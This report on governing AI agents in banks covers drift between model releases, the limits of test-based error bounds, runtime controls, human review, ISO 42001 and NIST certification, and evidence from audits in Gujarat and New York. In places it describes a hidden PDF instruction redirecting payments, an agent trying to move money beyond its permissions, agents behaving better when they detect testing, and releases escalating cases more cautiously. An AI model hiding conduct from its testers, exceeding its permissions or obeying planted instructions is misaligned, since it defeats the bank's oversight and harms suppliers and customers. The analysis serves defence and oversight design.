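Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured how much an AI model's decisions can change between releases even if the bank using it changes nothing. Han gave 32 constructed cases in credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spread over 185 days. Each release received the same instructions and ran each case three times. The second release reached the same usual decision as the first in all 32 cases. The third and fourth each matched the first in 29 cases (90.6 percent), but the three cases that differed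 were not the same for both. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy".

More cautious decisions may be better. With so few cases, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 percent. But a bank may have to explain a loan refusal months later, and by then it may be unable to rerun the model that made the decision. Banks' own models change too. In another of Han's tests, a routine refresh of a credit model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. A bank can store a copy of its old credit model, but it depends on Anthropic to keep an old version of Claude running.

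Providers also control the settings. Testers often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, so that they can repeat a run exactly. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set it to zero. At its default settings, the model gave its usual answer in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a clear credit approval to a person instead of approving it. So in Han's tests of strong hosted models, a new version changed far more decisions than chance did.

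The arrangement of agents also affects their decisions. Using a small open model with the temperature at zero, Han compared a single agent with a team of ten. Each setup repeated its own decisions perfectly, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. When the temperature was no longer fixed, a team of forty repeated its decisions more reliably than a team of five (87.5 percent against 75 percent), but it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including ones that smaller setups had cleared. A validator who measured only consistency would have recorded an improvement. The open model is much weaker than what a bank would deploy, though Han saw a similar loss of the ability to tell cases apart in a commercial model.

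Han describes the underlying problem as a gap between the evidence that an agent's authority calls for and the evidence the bank still has. It can be written as

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence available).

An agent that refuses loans requires much more evidence than one that only summarizes loan files. The available evidence shrinks with each upstream change that matters to the decision, unless the bank has preserved the earlier version. Han argues that these changes reduce the evidence, not the passage of time, and that a single release can make an old decision impossible to reconstruct. Han therefore wants banks to renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained records change materially, instead of reviewing it yearly. A bank can also close the gap between required and available evidence by keeping fuller records or giving the agent less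 authority.

Hsu and colleagues propose a similar rule. They would void an approval after a relevant change of model, a more consequential type of action, the removal of an important control or a new setting. In their two worked examples, an approval lasts a month at most. The evidence for an approval has three levels: the bank compiles its own documents and settings, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, or an independent assessor runs the tests. The bank separately grades the agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, its permitted actions and its controls. The overall grade is the lowest of the four, so good evidence about one cannot make up for weak evidence about another.

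A bank with 125 agents, each approved for one month at a time, would have to finish about six reviews every working day, which is feasible only if software does most of the testing. The scheme is still a draft for comment, and no bank has yet reported results from it.

### What 3,000 clean payments prove

Before the invoice agent goes live, the bank tests it on 3,000 payments for which staff already know the right answer. The agent makes no errors.

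If the tests are independent and resemble real payments, an agent with an error rate of *p* passes all 3,000 with probability (1 − *p*)^3,000. That probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. When every test passes, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

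At 100,000 payments a month, an error rate of 0.1 percent is 100 errors. The agent may make none, but the test cannot rule out 100. To lower the limit to one error a month, the bank would need about 300,000 error-free tests, which is three months of payments with a known right answer for each.

The true bound is probably higher, because the tests are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 150 suppliers, 20 from each, and the agent either can or cannot read a given supplier's layout. The bank has then run only 150 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent, or 2,000 payments a month. Running every invoice through ten copies of the agent adds little, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Having a second agent check the first also adds little if both run on the same model.

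Shared flaws can also make errors happen all at once. If errors are independent, an average of 100 a month will usually mean between 80 and 120, and the bank can budget for that. A flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of misdirecting all 100,000 payments produces the same average, but the bank cannot budget for it. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that when many agents are built on one model, the measure they use for the worst losses has a floor, however many agents there are, because adding agents does not diversify away the risk from the shared model. Their parameters are illustrative, so the proof establishes that a floor exists under their assumptions but not how high it is.

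The mix of invoices also changes. If the bank buys a foreign subsidiary, 2 percent of its invoices might now come in a format the agent has never seen. If the agent misreads one in ten of those, it makes 200 errors a month, twice the supposed maximum, even though the original test was sound. A new version of the underlying model creates a similar problem, because the bank hasn't tested that version and the old result is only weak evidence of how it will perform.

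The calculation is of little use against a deliberate attack, because it describes invoices that arrive by chance, and a fraudster chooses what to send. A fraudster might hide text in a PDF that instructs the agent to use a different bank account. If each variant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a fraudster who sends 3,000 variants has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse the one that worked. Hsu and colleagues want banks to test agents with hostile inputs and hidden instructions. Such tests find weaknesses, but even if an agent passes, the bank cannot know how many tricks its testers did not think of.

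### Monitoring payments and blocking them

The invoice agent is easier to monitor than a credit score in that some of its errors surface sooner. A bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, but an underpaid supplier complains within weeks. Suppliers are slower to report overpayments, so a bank that only counts complaints will miss many errors. Having staff check a random sample works better. If they check 3,000 payments a month and find no errors, the bank gets the same 0.1 percent bound as in the original test, but for the current model and mix of invoices.

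Sampling still finds a mistake only after the money has gone. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework includes real-time observation and monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, went further in July 2026, when it and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which Hsu and colleagues describe. In this design, software checks an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the firm's own controls and its risk thresholds before an action goes ahead, and records its decisions in a log that exposes tampering. This design supplies the checkpoint that Koch and Wellbrock found missing from ISO 42001 and NIST's risk framework.

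NIST has since started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which prioritizes security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. Its cybersecurity center has also opened a project on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorization. The payment system needs to verify which agent is calling and on whose authority, because otherwise another program could use a stolen credential to pay invoices.

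Hsu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how these controls would work together. A bank uses an agent to sort out failed payments and lets it read records, draft messages and write internal notes, but not move money. When the agent tries to move money anyway, the control software blocks the call and logs it. When the vendor ships a new model, the bank suspends the agent's approval until it has repeated the tests. The blocked call is the kind of near miss that people overseeing frontier AI need to know about, and a bank without runtime checks would have no record of it.

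### Human approval

Another way to protect the payments is to have a person approve them. The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and the practical ability to step in. The agency kept a human in the loop when its staff prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

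Some officials doubt that keeping a human in the loop deserves its reputation as a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

One reason to doubt human approval is that reviewers are unlikely to stay alert. If each of the invoice agent's 100,000 monthly payments takes one minute to approve, the work takes about 1,670 hours a month, or the full working time of about eleven people. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, each person will see an error every two or three days and approve about 1,000 correct payments in between. Hsu and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation, including studies of drivers who must take back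 control of a car, and conclude that people who supervise a competent system become slow and disengaged.

Their remedy is to grade the approval by how reviewers behave. If the logs show that reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others, the agent keeps its T2 tier. If reviewers accept everything within seconds, the bank must classify the agent as T3, whatever its policy requires. The bank can also test reviewers by planting false invoices among the real ones and blocking them before any money moves. Suppose it plants 50 in a month and reviewers catch 40. If real errors are about as hard to spot, reviewers would let through 20 of the 100 errors that the earlier test could not rule out. That is a big assumption, and Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also want staff protected,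 since a manager could use the results to punish slow reviewers.

Making a named executive answer for the agent's errors gives that executive a strong reason to insist on good controls, but accountability alone does not recover a mistaken payment. The bank should probably save human attention for the cases where it matters most. If 1 percent of payments, or 1,000 a month, are above some threshold, one clerk has time to spend nine minutes on each. Software limits can cover the rest. Hsu and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

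### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent partway through a task can be harder than retiring a credit score, which the bank can replace with the old one. The invoice agent may have sent a payment but not yet recorded it, so whoever takes over could pay the same invoice again. Hsu and colleagues want evidence that a T4 system can halt dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data and reverse changes. The bank also needs staff who can still pay invoices by hand, but it may have moved them to other jobs once the agent was working well.

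How quickly the bank shuts down a faulty agent matters just as much. The agent sends about 4,800 payments each working day. If a fault makes one in ten wrong and the bank takes two days to notice, about 960 bad payments go out before anyone stops the agent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring and intervention cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the harmful action in time, but a bank can give them time by holding every payment for 48 hours before release. A shutdown on the second day would then stop nearly all of the bad payments. The hold makes payment slower, which most suppliers would tolerate but a securities trader would not. If an action cannot be delayed, the bank has to deny the agent permission to take it.

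In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He also argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. The comparison suits banks well. They have long assumed that some employee will eventually steal or make a mistake, so the clerk who pays a supplier cannot also change the supplier's bank details. That rule works without anyone understanding the clerk's mind, so it protects against an AI agent in the same way.

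When a bank splits duties between two clerks, they have to conspire to defeat the control, but two agents on the same model might both accept the same forged letter. Agents also don't fear dismissal or prison, which deter many human insiders. A bank that follows Nadella's advice should therefore split duties between different models, or between a model and a person, and rely less on deterrence than it does with staff.

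### Whether existing frameworks are enough

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have the tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework is decent evidence for this view, since the agency could describe agents almost entirely under headings that banks already use. Examiners can ask who owns the invoice agent, what it may do, who tested it and what happens when it fails, which are much the same questions they asked about credit scores in 2011.

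Banks have wanted clearer rules. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House science office in October 2025 that a lack of regulatory clarity creates barriers. Six months later, the agencies gave banks more freedom with agents but reduced regulatory clarity. Hsu and colleagues call the result a vacuum in supervisory expectations. They want a common standard and warn that if a serious accident happens before one exists, regulators may respond with rules that are too crude.

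The strongest argument against the existing frameworks is that answers go out of date. A bank could answer all of an examiner's questions truthfully in January, and those answers could be wrong by March because its supplier had released a new model. Han's results make this a practical concern, and renewing an agent's approval after each change addresses much of it. A bank could adopt that rule without a new theory of model risk, but it would need automated tests, notice of changes from its supplier, and the discipline to suspend an agent that people depend on.

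A harder problem is that an AI agent, unlike a credit score, may recognize when it is being tested. Hsu and colleagues include among their research questions how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when this happens. An agent that behaved better during tests would defeat the 3,000-payment trial, the planted errors in its own work and the independent assessor, and nothing in bank validation prepares a team to detect this. Credentials, payment caps and delays would still work because they do not depend on the agent's good behavior, but only if the agent cannot get around them. Finding out whether it can takes the kind of security testing that frontier developers commission and few bank validators have been trained to do.

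## What standards require and what certificates and audits prove

Bank examiners can ask to see the test results for an AI agent, but customers and investors usually can't, and most companies that use AI have no examiner. Outsiders have to rely on published standards, which describe what a well-run AI program contains, and on auditors who check whether a company has one. The best-known documents are NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard to which Axis Bank and Bank Central Asia are certified.

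### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework has four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibility for AI across the organization. Map covers recording a system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. Measure covers testing the system and tracking its behavior. Manage covers deciding which risks matter most and acting on them. NIST lists under these functions 72 outcomes for organizations to aim for.

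A bank could apply all four functions to an agent that pays its suppliers. It would name an owner and add the agent to its inventory (govern), write down what the agent may do and how a wrong payment would affect a supplier (map), run the 3,000-payment trial (measure), and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable (manage). Some of the 72 outcomes closely match the elements of capacity. For example, people who did not build a system help to assess it, and staff have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

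NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests, so each organization chooses its own. Use of the framework is voluntary, and NIST neither inspects companies nor issues certificates. A small credit union can therefore adopt the parts it needs at little cost. But two banks that follow the framework may manage AI risk very differently, and outsiders must rely on the banks' own claims that they follow it.

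### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organization's AI management system, meaning its documented policies, roles and reviews for AI. At the bank, this would include the committee that approved the invoice agent, the committee's records, and the controls on the agent.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The company decides what its management system will cover (clause 4), and its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign roles (5). The company assesses risks and sets objectives (6), provides competent staff and documentation (7), and carries out its plans (8). It then monitors the results and audits itself, its top managers review the system (9), and it corrects what went wrong (10).

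ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, has nearly the same clauses as ISO 42001. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, therefore advise companies to extend their existing committees and internal audits to AI. They also suggest covering privacy, security and AI in one meeting, because clients complain of audit fatigue. Both work for Schellman, which certifies companies. Their advice saves time for scarce staff, but a security committee that takes on AI may have no member able to challenge a test of an AI agent.

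Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings, including AI policy, data and suppliers. The controls include a way for staff to report concerns, logs of what a system did, and a plan for telling users about incidents. Companies don't have to adopt every control. Each company determines whether it develops, provides or only uses AI, then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies the choices. A bank that buys its invoice agent might argue that the controls on training data are the supplier's responsibility. Manimbo and Sigman say that nearly all the controls apply to any organization to some extent, but that a company can share responsibility for a control with its suppliers or leave it to them.

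A customer who wants to know what a certificate means also has to read the statement of applicability, because two certified companies may have divided the same 38 controls with their suppliers in different ways.

### How a company gets certified

The company hires a certifier, such as Schellman, BSI or SGS. In the first stage of the audit, the auditors read the documents, including the statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready. In the second stage, they interview staff and check samples of records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. The company must correct any serious departure from the standard that they find before it can get a certificate. Certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*.

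Amazon Web Services (AWS) got its certificate in November 2024. A year later, AWS reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. That means the auditors saw nothing wrong in what they checked, which is usually a sample. If 5 percent of a company's several hundred impact assessments were badly incomplete, auditors who read 25 at random would have about a 28 percent chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

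Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) presents the new standard as a way for certifiers to demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability, and accreditation bodies can use it as a criterion for assessing them. AWS had already held its certificate for eight months when ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the earliest certificates predate the AI-specific rules.

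There appears to be no public worldwide count of ISO 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarizes the annual survey of certificates, which covers sixteen standards but not ISO 42001. It shows 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality standard, and 96,709 for ISO 27001. The ISO 9001 total was 837,978 a year earlier, but because the standard is mature, the increase more likely reflects which certifiers reported their data than real growth. The number of ISO 42001 certificates is probably a tiny fraction of either total. As late as January 2026, BSI described Axis Bank as the first financial institution in the world to hold one.

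### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the scope the company chooses, which can be narrow or wide. The AWS certificate initially covered four of the company's many services. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, states its scope in a footnote. Its certificate covers the management system behind its AI agents, tools and utilities, in the company's roles as producer and provider of AI, under a statement of applicability dated August 22, 2025.

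Anthropic discloses less publicly. It lists ISO 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, and deals with its consumer products separately. The certificate is unusually relevant to frontier risk if it also covers model development, as Bodkin and colleagues reported. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry nonprofit's register, shows only the name of the standard and the date October 21, 2025, not the systems covered or any findings. Customers who want those details have to request documents from Anthropic.

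A bank can conclude from the certificate that Anthropic's management system met the standard, but not that Claude will pay invoices correctly. Correct payment also depends on the bank's instructions, tools and permissions, which Anthropic's management system does not control. If the bank holds its own certificate, its auditors would check that it has a testing procedure and follows it. They would not normally test the agent, so both companies could be certified without either auditor having watched it pay an invoice.

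KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, disputes that certification is mainly about documentation, because a company has to show that its controls work consistently in practice. KPMG holds a certificate and sells help in getting one, but its point is fair. The second stage of the audit exists to check that controls work in practice, although a control can work consistently and still be too weak.

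*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains how weak controls can pass an audit. ISO 42001 requires companies to assess AI risks but gives limited guidance on how to measure a concept like "fairness". The paper uses the example of a model that leaks personal data. In published tests, when testers simply asked an early version of GPT-4 for email addresses it had been given, it revealed none. It revealed them in 51 percent of trials after testers showed it one example of such a disclosure, and in 84 percent after three examples. A company that ran only the easiest test could record the risk as trivial and still have an orderly risk register to show its auditors. The paper comes from Eticas, which sells AI audits, and current models may do much better, but companies would still choose their own tests. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, adds technical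 tests to the governance requirements.

### Risk to the company and risk to other people

An ISO 42001 certificate does not show that an AI product complies with the European Union's AI Act. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for that purpose. The most advanced is prEN 18286, a draft on quality management that completed its public enquiry in January 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith et al., 2026). The drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias had not yet reached that stage, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the law.

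People who wanted a separate standard argue that ISO 42001 manages risk to the organization, while the AI Act protects people outside it. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organization usually judges against its own objectives. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Quality management under prEN 18286 therefore centers on whether each high-risk product meets the law.

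For example, suppose an agent screens 20,000 job applicants a year, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk, and wrongly rejects 1 percent of them. The employer still fills its vacancies with good people, so the errors have almost no effect on its objectives. But 200 people have lost a fair chance at a job. An employer that looked only at its own objectives could honestly rate the risk as low.

The argument is partly overstated, because ISO 42001 does require companies to consider outsiders. Manimbo and Sigman describe an impact assessment that comes before the risk assessment and covers effects on individuals and groups as well as the business. The employer would have to write down that it is wrongly rejecting 200 people. The larger difference is who decides what to do about it. ISO 42001 lets the company set its own threshold for acceptable risk, while the AI Act makes the provider meet legislators'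 requirements and allows public authorities to take the product off the market.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. But a company could in principle record that drift as a risk, accept it and keep its ISO 42001 certificate.

### Whether certified companies behave differently

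ISO 42001 is too new for good evidence on its effects, but ISO 9001 dates from 1987. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel published a comparison of nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching ISO 9001 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were far more likely to survive. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates at the adopters fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

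This is mildly encouraging, though matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Managers who expect to grow may seek a certificate to win large customers, and their companies might have done well without one. The injury measure is the most relevant to AI oversight because it counts harm, and it improved the least. But ISO 9001 is about product quality, so a small effect on safety is not surprising.

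### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A company that certifies itself has a conflict of interest. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders tend not to regard internal AI audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. The usual remedy is an external auditor, but the company normally chooses and pays that auditor too. The best evidence on how much that matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

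Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams have to requalify every two years and can't audit more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files an inaccurate report can lose the right to audit. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

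Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. All 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions took part in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to recheck 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the rechecks.

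Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and the reported readings clustered just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

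The plants also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator in practice kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Because the changes were introduced together, the study doesn't show how much each one contributed, though it found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The comparison between the two groups of plants is useful for judging certificates because the plants under the old rules had professionally qualified external auditors and severe penalties on paper, yet their audit reports were still unreliable.

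More inspection did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, describes a separate part of the project in which they roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any punishment.

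### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine them for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

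The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio. If a tool passes 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although people suing under other laws may use that ratio as evidence.

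The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways. Two companies can buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the audit results in late 2023. The students searched as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. To comply, one company had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

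A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use a covered tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell which is true. As a result, researchers can't calculate how many employers violate the law, and a job applicant who finds no report has no good basis for a complaint.

The reports that employers did post looked reassuring, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyer might well recommend withholding an audit, because a single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500 in penalties, and a discrimination case can cost much more. So the published audits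 may be the favorable ones, though Wright and colleagues can't prove it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) then collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. In this larger set, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so not every employer hid its bad results. But even a good ratio was often uninformative, because 83 percent of audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants.

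Missing data can change a result a lot. Suppose the tool in the example above also screened 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, it passed 80 of 240 women, and the ratio drops to 0.67. If all were women whom it passed, it passed 120 of 240, and the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

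Some audits contained hardly any evidence about the tool. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually show no bias, whatever the tool does to real applicants. One auditor passed tools under its own criteria even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

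*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave the auditor or some future standards body to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should examine only the tool or the entire hiring decision.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted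 the city's technology office. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

The Comptroller's recheck resembles the one in Gujarat, except that it happened only once and covered documents, not the tools. It would not have revealed problems in the underlying data, so more than 17 audits may have been flawed.

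Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer whose tool discriminates has broken the law even if its paperwork is complete and correct.

### What made audits truthful, and whether ISO 42001 audits qualify

The Gujarat audits became more truthful once the plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors and an independent agency rechecked the work. It probably helped that the auditors were already measuring a physical quantity against a legal limit and reporting to a regulator that could punish the plant. Audits under the New York law and ISO 42001 lack most of these features.

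| | Gujarat, new rules | New York City law | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The employer | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The employer | The company |
| Who rechecks the work | An independent agency, for 20 percent of readings | The city, which reviewed 32 published audits in two years | An accreditation body, which checks the certifier |
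| What the auditor checks | Pollution, against a legal limit | Selection rates, with no limit | Policies, roles and records, against the standard |
| Who sees the result | The regulator | The public, if the employer posts it | The company, while the public sees a certificate |

Certifiers have safeguards. Schellman follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, has an independent committee to protect its impartiality, and keeps a public directory of the companies it has certified. The general rules also forbid certifiers to consult on management systems they certify. These measures are sensible, but they resemble the ones Gujarat had on paper, and auditors there still depended on their clients for the next contract. Duflo and colleagues name ISO 14001, the environmental standard, as another case where the audited company picks and pays its auditor.

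False reports may well be rarer under ISO 42001 than they were in Gujarat, because a certifier with hundreds of clients has a reputation and an accreditation to lose, and large companies can afford a proper audit. Nobody has run a similar experiment on ISO 42001, so the share of undeserved certificates is unknown.

A company that expects a system to do badly in an audit can leave it out of the scope, which is easier than pressuring the auditor. The auditor then reports truthfully on what remains. New York employers do something similar when they decide that the law does not cover their tool. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't fix this, but a customer or regulator could insist on a particular scope, such as every agent that can move money.

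The Gujarat method would work better for testing agents than for auditing management systems, because a second team can rerun the bank's 3,000 test payments but can't repeat a management review. A supervisor could choose a fifth of a bank's approved agents at random, send in testers whom the bank neither chose nor paid, and compare the error rates they find with those the bank recorded. The testers would have to use the same version of the underlying model as the bank did, because a new release could also change the error rates.

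## Who does the work and which skills they have

Most staff in AI compliance programs assess proposed uses of AI, write policies, read suppliers' contracts and keep records. Many of them came from privacy teams. A smaller group, mostly in banks, tests models as its main job. A supervisor who wanted to rerun a bank's 3,000 test payments would need testers who can set up an AI agent, send it awkward invoices and work out what its mistakes mean.

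### AI governance officers

An AI governance officer helps a company decide whether to go ahead with a proposed use of AI. If the marketing department wants a chatbot, the officer asks which customer data it will see, which laws apply and what the supplier has promised. The officer then sets conditions, records the decision and later checks whether the department met them. According to Sentinella and colleagues, the job requires an understanding of AI, experience in governance and compliance, and the ability to turn legislation into policies that staff can follow. A large company can divide this work among several people, while a small one looks for one person who can do all of it.

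In the case studies that Sentinella and colleagues collected, companies often had a written AI policy but no dedicated staff until they decided that AI was central to their strategy. Then they hired people or moved them from other teams, and newer programs tended to pick managers with a background in a field like privacy. These managers bring methods from their old field, and a common shortcut is to add some questions about AI to the company's existing privacy assessment. That works reasonably well for a chatbot that handles customer records, but it could easily miss the risk from an agent that sees no personal data but has permission to delete a production database.

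The survey behind these findings asked, "Is your organization currently working on AI governance?" The 77 percent who said yes may have meant anything from a draft policy to a team of twenty. Even among organizations that did not use AI, 30 percent said yes. The survey comes from the IAPP, a professional association that began in privacy and sells training, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. People who answer a governance survey probably work at companies that take the subject more seriously than most.

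When asked what made AI governance hard to deliver, 49 percent of respondents chose a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, and the same share chose a lack of understanding of their compliance obligations. Only 13 percent chose the absence of professional training or certificates. A shortage of qualified AI professionals was also a less common answer than a lack of understanding. Sentinella and colleagues give its share as 23.5 percent in the text and 31 percent in a chart.

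### Privacy staff with a second job

Companies pay more for people who do both privacy and AI governance. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025 for *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. The median salary was $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both, 38 percent more than for privacy alone. This gap may mean that few people have both skills, but companies may also give AI work to their most senior privacy staff, who already earned more. The IAPP also ran this survey, and at least 77 percent of respondents held one of its certificates.

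Privacy teams appear to be shrinking. ISACA, an association best known for certifying IT auditors, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026*. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of respondents expected their budget to fall over the next year, and 22 percent expected it to rise. Different people answer each year, which may explain some of the drop in team size. If the figures are roughly right, though, companies are giving new AI duties to smaller teams. If each member of a five-person team spends one day a week on AI, the company has the equivalent of one full-time AI governance officer and four privacy staff, compared with eight a year earlier.

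The survey doesn't establish that AI caused the cuts, but it shows that technical staff are the hardest to find. Technical expertise was the most common skills gap, named by 54 percent, and 47 percent said their technical privacy team was understaffed. The same technical staff would have to test AI agents.

### Validators and internal auditors

Model validators usually have a degree, often a doctorate, in a quantitative subject such as statistics, physics or economics, and learn the rest on the job. A new validator might rebuild a colleague's credit-scoring model using a different method, find the applicants whose scores differ between the two versions, and work out which version is wrong. The validator also has to write up the finding so that it holds up when challenged by the developers, who know the model better and want to use it.
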